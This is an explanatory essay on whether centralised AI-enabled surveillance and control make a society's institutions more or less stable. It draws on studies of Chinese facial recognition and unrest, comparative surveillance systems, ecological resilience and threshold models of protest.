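# Does centralised AI-enabled control of society make institutions more stable or less?

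## What centralised AI-enabled control is and what the dispute is about

Centralised AI-enabled control is the use of artificial intelligence by one decision-making centre to monitor, predict, direct or coerce most of a society. The centre could be a ruling party, an elected government, a company or, so far only in theory, a world authority. The dispute is about whether such control makes institutions more stable or more likely to fail. Institutions are the lasting rules and bodies through which people govern a society, such as courts, legislatures, ministries, markets and the press.

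Some people expect centralised AI-enabled control to make institutions more stable. A central authority that sees trouble forming can stop it before it spreads, and a ruler who needs fewer informers and police has fewer people around him who could change sides. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) goes further, arguing that surveillance, machine persuasion and autonomous weapons together might let a small group lock in its hold on society, perhaps permanently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes the phrase "infinitely stable dictatorships". Many who make the argument fear this outcome. Others would accept some centralised control because they think only close central surveillance can stop someone from releasing an engineered pandemic or a comparably dangerous weapon.

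The opposing view is that such control weakens the institutions it is meant to protect. Frightened people hide their opinions, so the central government has incomplete information, and a fault in one model causes the same mistake everywhere the model is used. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) adds reasons specific to AI. A police state cannot threaten a software agent into confessing or count on its loyalty. Governments that justify their rule by prosperity also need the growth that AI promises, but that growth may come with many redundant and resentful workers.

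Some of this worry exists inside the regimes. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in an official journal that AI could endanger the Communist Party's hold on power through faked recordings and cheaper cyberattacks, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). He called for more party control over AI. A security chief has an interest in stressing threats, so his article is weak evidence that the danger is large, but it does show that the government sees AI as both a tool and a hazard.

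The two camps also tend to mean different things by "stable", which can refer to little public unrest, a long-lived regime, or a society that can keep working after a shock.

### The four functions

Controlling a society takes four kinds of work: gathering information about people, predicting what they will do, deciding what to do about them, and enforcing the decision or persuading people to accept it. States did all of this long before computers, with informers, card files and clerks.

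Informers are familiar almost everywhere. Small Wars Journal lists the *mukhbir* of the Arab world, the Russian *stukach* and the Chinese *gaomizhe*. Informers see only their own circle, and somebody has to record and file their reports. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* recounts that during the Vietnam War, a US Army programme called CONUS Intel ran some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 files per agent. China now has over 600 million surveillance cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026).

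Cameras alone do little if nobody has time to watch the footage. According to a specialist cited by The Living Library, the bottleneck shifted some time ago from collecting information to analysing it quickly. AI therefore contributes to information gathering mainly by speeding up analysis. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, drawing on a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that the latest cameras from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision let an officer type a description, such as a woman in a red hat, and get back the matching clips. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) cites a European official who valued the ability to search for behaviour instead of objects.

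Prediction is harder than recognition. The political scientist Minxin Pei told the *Financial Times* that China's older network reacts to events and is poor at predicting the intentions of people who are not already on a watch list. The newer cameras send alerts when a crowd forms, a car swerves or someone on a bridge seems suicidal. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) reports that Chinese security projects also feed satellite images, noise sensor data, social media posts and reports from social services into models for predictive policing. But detecting a crowd as it forms does not prove that a system can predict who will join one months later.

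Software can now recommend decisions that clerks once made by applying rules to files, and in some places it recommends prison sentences. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that Beijing is pressing courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences as well as to handle routine paperwork. They warn that this could weaken a defence lawyer's ability to appeal. Many models produce recommendations without reasons that a court could examine, whereas a clerk can be asked to explain his decision.

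Authorities can enforce rules simply by exposing people who break them. When Lao Duan, a man on a blacklist for unpaid loans, visited Beijing, the city's system recognised him at an intersection and put his face, name and identity number on a billboard that called him untrustworthy. Online, AI systems delete banned posts within seconds. The state can also use the same channels for persuasion. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes how China's internet controls promote the state's version of events as well as blocking others.

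AI saves labour in all four functions, and this changes which laws a government can seriously try to enforce. China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since mid-2026, forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. No state could post an inspector in every home, and Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. Their argument, made a few months after the law took effect, rests on the scale of enforcement required.

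### Who might hold the control

An authoritarian state is the usual example, and most of the evidence comes from China. Nearly every argument on both sides applies to such a state, which can use AI to break up opposition early but whose subjects also have the most reason to lie to it. Carrozza and her co-authors at the Peace Research Institute Oslo think the effect may be larger in countries that are only now sliding towards autocracy. China added its digital tools to a decades-old system of neighbourhood committees and local party officials. A government without such a system can now buy important parts of the digital technology ready-made.

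A working democracy is supposed to replace its rulers, so stability there means preserving the rules by which voters, judges and legislators can remove or restrain them. The risk comes from pooling data that agencies already hold and automating the offices that act on it. The magazine The Argument points out that the American surveillance system built after 2001 grows more powerful merely because the government can analyse its data better. The Pentagon has made deals to run commercial language models on its classified networks. Foreign intelligence programmes also hold large quantities of Americans' communications, collected without a warrant, and Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* treats these as a further source for such models. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) focuses on emergencies, arguing that powers a government adopts in a crisis can become permanent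 unless a sunset clause ends them automatically.

A company has no police force or courts, so it could control most of a society only through people's dependence on its systems or through a state that buys from it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant imagined the three largest AI corporations selling a critical mass of data to a government that then used it for surveillance. It is hard to say whether the corporations or the government would be in control in that scenario. For a small group that seizes a state from within, the most important argument is that it would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) names the AI systems themselves as another possible holder of power, but in that case people would have lost control to machines rather than to a human centre.

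Nobody has built a world authority. The case for one rests almost entirely on preventing catastrophe, since a national government cannot police a laboratory in another country. The argument about permanence is also strongest for a world authority, because no foreign rival could defeat it and opponents could not organise from exile. But there would be no neighbour whose better results could expose a mistaken policy.

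Evidence about one of these cases is therefore a poor guide to another. For example, counting protests in China does little to help predict whether an American agency's data pool would survive an election.

### Centralisation comes in degrees

Real systems, including China's, fall well short of one centre that sees and directs everything. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 official procurement notices and related documents and found that coordination among the country's cameras was partial at best. The technology has advanced since then, but the administrative problem remains. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND study, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) conclude that Xi Jinping centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. They regard AI platforms as a way to work around that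 bureaucracy, which stays in place.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) come closest to a measured comparison across countries in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They traced six systems in use under different kinds of government through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other databases, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for features that serve authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight, keeping safeguards that exist only on paper, or arresting people before they have done anything. They used publicly available audits, tender notices, leaked screenshots, testimony and press investigations.

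| System | Where | What it does | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, China | Pools data on residents to flag supposed security threats | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow, Russia | Recognises faces in the metro | Expanding |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommends people as military targets | Reportedly out of use, unconfirmed |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Match faces in the street to suspects | Expanding |
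| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, Netherlands | Flags possible welfare fraud | Shut down after bias audits |
| Flock Safety number-plate readers | United States | Record passing cars for police and private customers | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues define centralisation as how far executive authorities control or influence a system and how many inputs and data sources connect to it. On that definition, IJOP and Sfera are the most centralised of the six systems. IJOP combines biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority, and even includes records of second-hand car sales. Sfera began as a way to pay metro fares by facial recognition. By 2022, police had detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after the system identified them, and past protesters reported arrests just before major holidays, when no protest was under way. Russia's biometric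 data law exempts law enforcement from its limits. Sania and colleagues conclude that centralised systems suit authoritarian use because few bodies can veto them, the executive can easily capture whatever oversight exists, and new databases are easy to connect.

Flock Safety's network is the most fragmented. A private company makes the cameras, businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens own the recordings, and police forces search them. Officers must log a reason for each search, but many enter something too vague to audit. Federal agencies can get around state laws through informal sharing, and the company cannot detect abuse by its own users. The authors conclude that dispersed control also enables authoritarian practice, because nobody is responsible for the whole network or able to dismantle it.

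Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the enabling features did not line up with regime type across the comparison as a whole. In *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, Bernard (2026) still noticed a partial pattern: the Chinese and Russian systems served information control and pre-emptive repression, while empty safeguards were more of a problem in the American and Israeli systems.

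The study's six cases cannot support a general law, and its verdict on fragmentation rests on Flock alone. Its definition also combines central command with data integration, though a system can have one without the other. Flock scores low on central command, yet the authors list it among the systems with widespread data integration because it connects to national police databases. If a government later gained command of the network, much of the data would already be integrated. The authors did not look for features that restrain authoritarian use, so the comparison cannot settle which end of the scale is worse. The study also measures practices rather than stability. A camera network that nobody can dismantle is durable, but its durability may weaken the city council that tried to regulate it.

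In Amsterdam, by contrast, officials tested SlimmeCheck, found that it performed worse than the existing procedure, and ended it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI power is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold someone to account for them.

### What still depends on people

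By 2026 AI systems had become good at identifying people from scattered pieces of information. In tests for *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, an agent (a language model that searches and plans by itself) identified the people behind anonymised interviews, taking minutes for each where a human investigator would need hours. Such results suggest that agents could give an unskilled worker the capabilities of a team of trained analysts, according to MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US*.

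Several of the best-documented AI surveillance and control systems still rely on human judgement, although *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists "no human in the loop" among the common features of such systems. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors in China and found that the software still needs human reviewers for cultural and political judgement, though they expect that need to shrink. The US immigration agency planned to hire 28 full-time analysts to monitor social media alongside its AI tools, according to Quartz's *The AI surveillance state isn't coming. It's here*. In Xinjiang, investigators found that despite the sophisticated cameras, simple rules written by people determined whom IJOP marked for detention.

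Human involvement may be minimal, however. Israeli analysts who were supposed to verify Lavender's targets reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each, enough to check that the person was male. At the other extreme, China's system still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, whose staff visit people at home.

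## What it means for a society's institutions to be stable

Political scientists have never settled on one meaning of "stability". Svensson (1986), in *Stability, Crisis and Breakdown*, cites a review by Leon Hurwitz that found five approaches, among them the absence of violence, the length of time a government lasts and the absence of structural change. The dispute over centralised AI-enabled control involves five meanings, which overlap with Hurwitz's only in part:

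- Order is a low frequency of visible disturbance, such as protest, crime or violence.
- Regime survival is the continued rule of the same group under the same basic rules of access to power. In a democracy, only the rules have to survive.
- Continuity of institutions means that they go on doing the work that defines them, whoever governs.
- Resilience is the capacity to absorb a large or unexpected shock and keep working.
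- Lock-in is a state of affairs so well protected against change that it could last for centuries or longer.

Order can be a poor guide to whether a regime will survive. Zine Ben Ali had ruled Tunisia for more than two decades, most of them quiet, when he fled in January 2011 after some weeks of protest. Soldiers and civilians who had backed him then helped to move the country towards democracy, as the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recount in *New Data Set*. Italy, by contrast, has kept the constitution that took effect in 1948 despite frequent changes of government. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme risks, told Knowledge at Wharton that Italy had been through 60 such changes since the war and that they were inconsequential.

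A ruler can also keep himself in power by weakening the institutions around him. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's allies in Venezuela's legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and gave the new seats to his supporters. Chávez stayed in power until he died in 2013, and his chosen successor followed him. The court kept its name and went on issuing judgments, but it no longer restrained the government. Anyone who judged continuity only by whether the court still existed would have missed the change.

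Building on work by Keith Dowding and Richard Kimber, Svensson treats a regime or an institution as stable when it can prevent threats from forcing a change in the features that identify it. Whether it counts as stable therefore depends on which features one picks. In Germany between 1930 and 1932, parliamentary government gave way to cabinets that answered only to the president. Svensson calls this a crisis and a form of instability, though not yet a breakdown, because only some of the republic's defining features had gone.

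On the same definition, a regime can survive without being stable. It may last only because nothing has seriously threatened it, which Svensson calls "unstable persistence", and only a crisis reveals whether it could have coped. This makes early suppression hard to interpret. If police use AI to break up every protest while it is still ten people on a corner, they may have shown that the government can deal with threats, or they may have prevented the kind of crisis that would reveal whether it can.

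Political lock-in has no historical example. It would require either institutions resilient enough to absorb every shock for centuries or a world in which serious shocks stopped occurring. An absence of unrest does not show that either condition holds, and neither does a regime's survival for fifty years.

### Measuring how long a regime lasts

Even if stability means only regime survival, the answer can depend on how survival is measured. Geddes and her co-authors recorded when and how 280 autocratic regimes began and ended between 1946 and 2010. They distinguish how long a leader lasts, how long a regime lasts and how long a country stays autocratic without a break. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, his successor Hosni Mubarak came from the same inner circle and ruled by the same basic rules, so the regime survived the change of leader. When the Shah of Iran fell in 1979,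 a clerical regime replaced the monarchy, but a count of autocratic years would show no break.

Geddes and colleagues found that treating a leader's time in office as the life of the regime underestimates how long autocracies last by about 50 percent, while counting only democratisation as the end of a regime overestimates it by 100 percent. As an example, they cite Adam Przeworski and his co-authors, who concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Przeworski's team counted a dictatorship as ended only when democracy replaced it, so they showed only that crises do not make democratisation more likely. A claim that AI helps dictatorships to last is ambiguous in the same way unless it is clear whether "last" refers to the leader, the regime or autocracy itself.

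Such claims can be compared using the hazard rate, which is the chance that a regime or institution ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If the hazard rate h is constant, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t, and half of a group of regimes will have ended after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h) years. That is about 23 years at a hazard rate of 3% and about 69 years at 1%. Geddes and colleagues put the yearly failure rate at about 2% for monarchies and 13% for military regimes.

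A government that used AI to cut its hazard rate from 3% to 1% would therefore triple its half-life. It would still have only a 37% chance of lasting a century, and lock-in would need a far lower rate. Real hazard rates also change over time, for instance rising when a ruler dies without an agreed heir, so the formula is useful for comparing how stable governments are but doesn't predict how long one will last.

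Seeing a regime last ten years barely helps an observer tell whether its annual hazard rate is 3% or 1%. A regime with the higher rate has a 74% chance of surviving any given decade, and one with the lower rate has a 90% chance.

### Small fluctuations and large shocks

The idea that a system can fluctuate greatly and still be hard to destroy owes much to ecology. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) distinguished two properties that other ecologists had treated as one. He defined "stability" as the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, so a system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. He defined "resilience" as the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among the system's parts.

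These can differ because a system may be able to settle into any of several conditions. Each condition has what Holling called a domain of attraction, the range of states from which the system returns to it. A lake can recover quickly from small disturbances but have a narrow domain, so that one large disturbance moves it into a different condition, perhaps permanently.

Holling's best-known case is the spruce budworm, an insect with six recorded outbreaks in the forests of eastern Canada between the early 1700s and the time he wrote. Between outbreaks, predators keep the budworm rare, and balsam fir crowds the spruce and birch. When several dry years occur while mature fir is plentiful, the budworm multiplies faster than its predators can eat it and destroys much of the fir. Spruce and birch then recover, and young fir grows up among them. The budworm and fir populations fluctuate widely,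 but without these fluctuations fir would drive out the other trees.

Fish in the Great Lakes had the reverse combination. Before 1930, fishermen took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish over long periods until the populations suddenly collapsed, and the fish did not return to their old numbers when fishing eased. Holling inferred that managing a fishery for the largest steady yield might reduce resilience.

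He also describes an experiment with mites that bears more directly on centralisation. When predatory mites and their prey could move freely through an enclosure, their numbers swung more and more widely. When the experimenters put up barriers that slowed movement, both species persisted, because mites from one part of the enclosure could resettle parts where their species had died out.

Holling showed all this for ecosystems. Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, traces the spread of his vocabulary to public health planning and the protection of critical infrastructure, but his findings are harder to apply to societies. A government can learn from a small riot and also from a large one in another country, whereas a forest cannot learn from what happens to other forests. Persistence is also not always desirable. A forest may "persist" through the death of most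 of its mature fir, but nobody would call it a success if a city persisted through a comparable loss of life.

Holling accepted that constancy is a sensible aim for a device built to work in a narrow, predictable range of conditions. Whether it is a sensible aim for a state therefore depends largely on how predictable the state's shocks are.

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, modelled a system that someone has tuned to predictable shocks. They used a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each empty or occupied by a tree. A spark lands on one site, and if a tree is there, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the density of trees planted minus the average share of the grid that burns.

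With random planting, the yield rises with density only up to a critical point. Above that density, most trees form one connected mass, and a single spark can destroy nearly everything. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can plant far more densely by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks. The best designs put more firebreaks where sparks are more common. Carlson and Doyle got yields above 0.9 this way, with smaller fires on average than in the random forest.

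A forest tuned to one pattern of sparks has large unbroken stands of trees where the designer expected no sparks. If sparks then start landing evenly across the grid, large fires become more frequent than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak is also enough to let a fire through. Forests with randomly placed trees don't have this sensitivity, because their layout isn't tuned to any pattern of sparks. Carlson and Doyle called the tuned condition "highly optimized tolerance", meaning that the system is robust to the shocks its designer planned for and fragile to others.

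A design's fragility depends on what the designer is trying to maximise. Carlson and Doyle pointed out that a designer can guard against design flaws or several sparks at once by accepting a lower yield. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* solves the forest model mathematically and describes a more cautious kind of design, called COLD, which avoids total ruin and is more robust even when the optimiser makes no mistakes. A ruler who wanted above all to avoid collapse could, in principle, choose a similar design and accept more everyday disorder.

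Carlson and Doyle described their model as "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system", and they did not test it on governments. But it clearly resembles predictive policing. Software that learns from records of past unrest will send officers to the districts and groups that caused trouble before, much as the model's designer puts firebreaks where sparks have landed. A threat from elsewhere, such as a split inside the security service, would meet fewer barriers.

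The analogy understates the danger to a government in one way and overstates it in another. It understates the danger because sparks land at random, while a plotter looks for an unguarded place. It overstates the danger because the firebreaks in the model never move. A government with fast analysis could move its officers within hours, if it noticed that the pattern of threats had changed.

A history of rare, enormous collapses would not by itself prove that a state had been tuned too finely. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) compares two mechanisms that can each produce many small events and a few huge ones. In highly optimized tolerance, the huge events come through gaps left by the system's design. In self-organized criticality, the system's own dynamics bring it to a point where a small event can set off a very large one. Blaming central design for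 a collapse would therefore require evidence that the damage came through gaps in that design.

Taleb and Treverton make a similar claim about states in *The Calm Before the Storm* (2015). They argue that centralisation reduces local failures, such as provincial officials pocketing public money, but increases the risk of national ones, such as a disastrous reform. Taleb made a similar point in *Risk and Robustness*, a 2014 interview with The Global Observatory, when he said, "You don't avoid having big fires by avoiding small fires." Taleb and Treverton add that governments that suppress small ups and downs lose the benefits of minor crises, which reveal weaknesses nobody could otherwise see and give institutions practice in correcting mistakes.

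The essay lists five signs of a fragile country: centralised government, an undiversified economy, heavy debt, little political change and no record of surviving past shocks. Its main example is Syria, which looked calm in early 2011 compared with turbulent Lebanon. By the end of 2013 the Syrian war had killed more than 100,000 people, while Lebanon's rate of violent death that year was lower than Washington, D.C.'s. In 2007, before the war, Taleb had written that Syria and Saudi Arabia faced a larger risk of chaos than Italy.

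This is thin evidence for a general law. Taleb and Treverton chose their cases and did not test the five signs statistically. Saudi Arabia, which Taleb named alongside Syria, came through the Arab Spring with its monarchy intact. Syria fits the five signs badly, since its economy was fairly diversified before the war and the regime had survived an uprising in Hama in 1982. Taleb and Treverton also list Thailand among the countries that the Asian financial crisis may have strengthened, though its army had taken power in a coup only months before their essay was published.

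Syria also shows why the five meanings of stability need to be kept separate. Order collapsed in 2011, but Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The essay is persuasive that calm is weak evidence of resilience, but it does not establish that calm causes fragility.

### Does suppression store risk or remove it?

A period without disturbances can give a misleading impression of a society's stability. Suppose Society A has 20 small disturbances a decade, each of which reduces output by 0.1% of a year's total. Society B has no small disturbances, but every year it has a 5% chance of a disaster that would reduce output by 30% of a year's total. Over a decade, Society A loses 20 × 0.1%, or 2% of a year's output, while Society B's expected loss is 10 × 5% × 30%, or 15%. Yet Society B has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of getting through the decade with no disturbance.

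In most decades, then, anyone who counted disturbances or added up losses would prefer B. B has a 21% chance of staying calm for 30 years, long enough for officials to spend whole careers in a system that seems to work.

If anything, the example makes B look better than it is, because it treats one loss of 30% as no worse than 300 losses of 0.1%. Harm often grows faster than the size of the shock. Taleb and Treverton argue, for example, that a $30 fall in the price of a barrel of oil hurts Saudi Arabia much more than twice as badly as a $15 fall. A loss of 30% in one year could bring down courts and ministries that a loss of 0.1% would barely affect.

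However, the result depends heavily on the 5% figure. B would do as well as A if its yearly chance of disaster were about 0.67%, or once in 150 years. If A also ran some risk of disaster, as real societies do, B would do as well as A if its yearly risk were about 0.67 percentage points higher than A's. The example shows that a calm society can be the more dangerous one, but it gives no reason to think that suppressing small disturbances raises the chance of a large one.

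The main reply to Taleb and Treverton is that suppression may remove risk instead of storing it. Putting out small forest fires is dangerous because unburnt wood piles up. Political anger may build up in the same way, but it may also fade, or the government may deal with the complaint behind it. Protesters who never meet do not build the organisation that a revolution needs. Health workers ended smallpox by containing outbreaks wherever they found them, and no larger natural epidemic followed. If suppression prevented society A's 20 disturbances without changing its chance of disaster, the society would save 2% of a year's output each decade, before counting the cost of the system and the harm to people living under it.

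Evidence on the size and timing of disturbances could show whether suppression stores risk or removes it. If it stores risk, longer periods of calm should be followed by larger disturbances, and the hazard rate should rise as quiet years accumulate. If it removes risk, disturbances should become rarer without becoming larger, and the hazard rate should stay level or fall.

*Political Coerciveness and Turmoil* examines 73 nations over more than 20 years to see whether coercion is associated with more or less violence. To tell whether coercion removes the risk of violence or lets it build up, such a comparison would also have to track the size of each outbreak and the length of the calm before it. It would have to allow for the possibility that rulers suppress hardest where they already expect trouble, which would make suppression look more dangerous than it is.

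Finance has longer records. According to getAbstract, which summarises work by the economists Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer, more than 200 years of data from many countries suggest that long calm in markets foreshadows banking crises. That supports the storage view for banks, where lenders who have seen no losses for years lend more freely. Applying it to a police state would require identifying what builds up there in place of bad loans.

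Temporary lapses in control might show whether control removes the risk of unrest or only postpones it, sooner than waiting for regimes to fall. A surveillance system may break down for a month, or a government may relax the rules in some provinces and keep them in others. If control had only postponed unrest, unrest should then surge above its level before the controls began. If control had removed the risk, unrest should return slowly, if at all, and rise no higher than that earlier level. Accidental breakdowns would be the better test, because governments are likely to relax controls where they already feel safe.

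## Whether AI surveillance prevents unrest

The main argument that AI surveillance keeps a regime in power concerns how protests grow. It has four steps:

1. Most people join a revolt only if they expect enough others to join.
2. Surveillance scares off the people who would go first, or tells the police whom to arrest.
3. Without those people, protests stay small or never start.
4. A regime that faces few large protests lasts longer.

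There is reasonable evidence that surveillance reduces some kinds of unrest, at least for a few years. The evidence that this keeps a regime in power longer is much weaker.

### How small differences decide whether a crowd forms

The standard model of how a crowd grows comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. He defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that person would have to see join first. A radical who expects to gain much from a riot and suffer little from an arrest has a low threshold, while a respectable citizen's may be 80% or 90%. People with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter called "instigators", will riot even if nobody else does.

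Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. One person has each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the riot would end with one person, because nobody else would join a single rioter. The average threshold would barely change, from 49.5 to 49.51.

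More generally, let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. If n people are rioting, F(n) people are willing to riot, so the riot stops growing at the first n for which F(n) = n. This n is 100 in the original crowd and 1 in the altered crowd.

In the model, police would benefit from knowing each person's threshold. If they remove the person with threshold k from the original crowd, the riot stops at k people. Arresting the instigator prevents the riot, while arresting the person with threshold 90 still leaves 90 people rioting. Police who don't know the thresholds could instead frighten everyone a little. Raising each threshold by one is enough to prevent the original riot, because nobody is then willing to start it.

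It also shows how calm can end abruptly. A crowd with one instigator and 99 people whose thresholds are all 90 would produce one protester on an ordinary day, just as the altered crowd does. If an outsider willing to march alone then joined each crowd, everyone in the altered crowd would protest, but in the other crowd only the instigator and the outsider would. Police who had counted protesters the day before would have had no warning, and people who hide their views from the police also hide them from one another.

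Real crowds probably depend less on any one person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to small differences in a crowd's makeup. If people sometimes join on impulse, someone else may take the place of a person who was kept away. To stop a riot reliably, police would then have to remove or deter several people with neighbouring thresholds for joining.

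The model also assumes that people can see how many others have joined. Phones and social media make this easier, but they also help the police watch people. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) models both effects using game theory and concludes that new technology may, on balance, strengthen authoritarian control.

*Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes work by Han Zhang, who points out that information alone does not prevent protest, because someone has to act on it. Dictators have relied on local police and neighbourhood workers to do so, and until recently could barely check whether these people were really patrolling and reporting. Zhang calls digital surveillance a "two-layer panopticon", which suggests that the technology may matter as much for monitoring the police and neighbourhood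 workers as for monitoring citizens.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence about AI in *AI-tocracy*. They collected 9,267 instances of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also collected almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and picked out those that police and other security agencies had signed with any of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. Their unit of comparison was one prefecture (the level of government between the county and the province) in one quarter of a year.

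Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an episode of unrest, along with more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits were desk staff. These purchases show that officials expected the technology to work, but they also make its effect hard to measure. If police buy AI where there is unrest, the prefectures with the most AI will tend to have the most unrest, even if the AI is suppressing some of it.

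The researchers therefore looked for a cause of unrest that police purchases could not influence, and they used the weather. A statistical procedure selected the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures. Weather alone predicted little. It mattered on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China, when many places were presumably close to unrest and local conditions, such as thunder, affected where it broke out. The researchers could then check whether the same conditions led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI.

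It did. The table shows how much unrest rose, in standard deviations, when the weather became one standard deviation more favourable to it. The figures come from the version of the analysis that allows for differences in local income.

| Technology already bought | Rise in unrest with an average amount of it | Rise in unrest with one standard deviation more | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 | 25% |
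| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 | 62% |
| Facial recognition bought by other agencies | 0.94 | 0.89 | 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

Beraja and colleagues say that AI and cameras together cut the weather's influence on unrest in half, though their coefficients imply a slightly larger reduction. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. That fits the threshold model, since without recognition software the police can see a crowd on camera but cannot easily identify who started it.

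The last row is a placebo test. AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest. If the main result arose because well-run prefectures both buy new technology and have less unrest, this AI should have appeared to calm people too. A history of unrest did not change a prefecture's response to the weather, and allowing for police hiring left the main result nearly unchanged.

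The result for police AI without cameras is statistically fragile, because it is significant at the 5% level in two of the four versions of the analysis and only at the 10% level in the others. The tests also cannot rule out every difference between prefectures. For example, police forces that bought more AI may have been more capable in other ways.

The 25% is how much AI weakened the effect of one particular push towards unrest, not how much it reduced unrest overall. In average weather, unrest was lower by less than 0.01 standard deviations where police had one standard deviation more AI. In the same weather, prefectures with more AI and cameras combined had more unrest, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Both figures could be due to police buying equipment where they expected unrest, so they don't show that the technology is useless. But the study is better evidence that AI limits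 surges in unrest than that it reduces everyday unrest.

"Unrest" is also a broad term here. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats. The researchers found similar results for all three types. The records come from the news, so they leave out events that no outlet reported.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI contributes to the Chinese state's power to coerce, but that it is not yet the main source of China's political stability.

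The researchers also found that firms produced more software after their first contract with a security agency in a prefecture that had recently had above-median unrest. Within two years, a firm had produced about ten more products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6%. The increase included commercial software, and the firm became roughly three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression could therefore lead to better AI, which would make repression more effective. The researchers call a regime in this position an "AI-tocracy".

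If this loop is strong, a dictatorship could avoid an old weakness of such regimes, that entrepreneurs stop inventing things when they are frightened or expropriated. But this does not mean that autocracy is good for growth. Beraja told Dizikes (2023), in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, that the study does not contradict earlier research finding that democratic institutions produce more growth over time.

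In simulations by Gomes (2026, *AI-tocracy dynamics*), a deeply autocratic regime can coexist with fast progress in AI over the long run if its surveillance is effective. If the government is bad at extracting useful data from society, deeper autocracy goes with declining AI technology, lower output and lower welfare. A government that wrongly assumes its surveillance works could therefore damage its economy. The model takes the effectiveness of surveillance as given, so it is not evidence that real surveillance works.

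### What governments do with better information

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) studies what Chinese officials did when surveillance improved. Xu starts from the choice every dictator faces between buying support with benefits that go to everyone, such as healthcare, and arresting the people most likely to organise against the government. Arrests are cheaper, but only if the government knows whom to arrest. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and less generous public spending.

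Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that China introduced in stages from the early 2000s. It linked population records to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop him. Later stages added street cameras and, more recently, facial recognition. Because counties completed the system at different times, Xu could compare the change in counties with it to the change in counties without it.

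Counties that had completed the first stage spent 11.6% more on public security than the others. A more conservative method gave 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Police detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year in the counties chosen to pilot the street cameras. The average was 0.13 per county, so the number nearly doubled. Xu's prisoner records are incomplete, but the increase remained when he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are most common.

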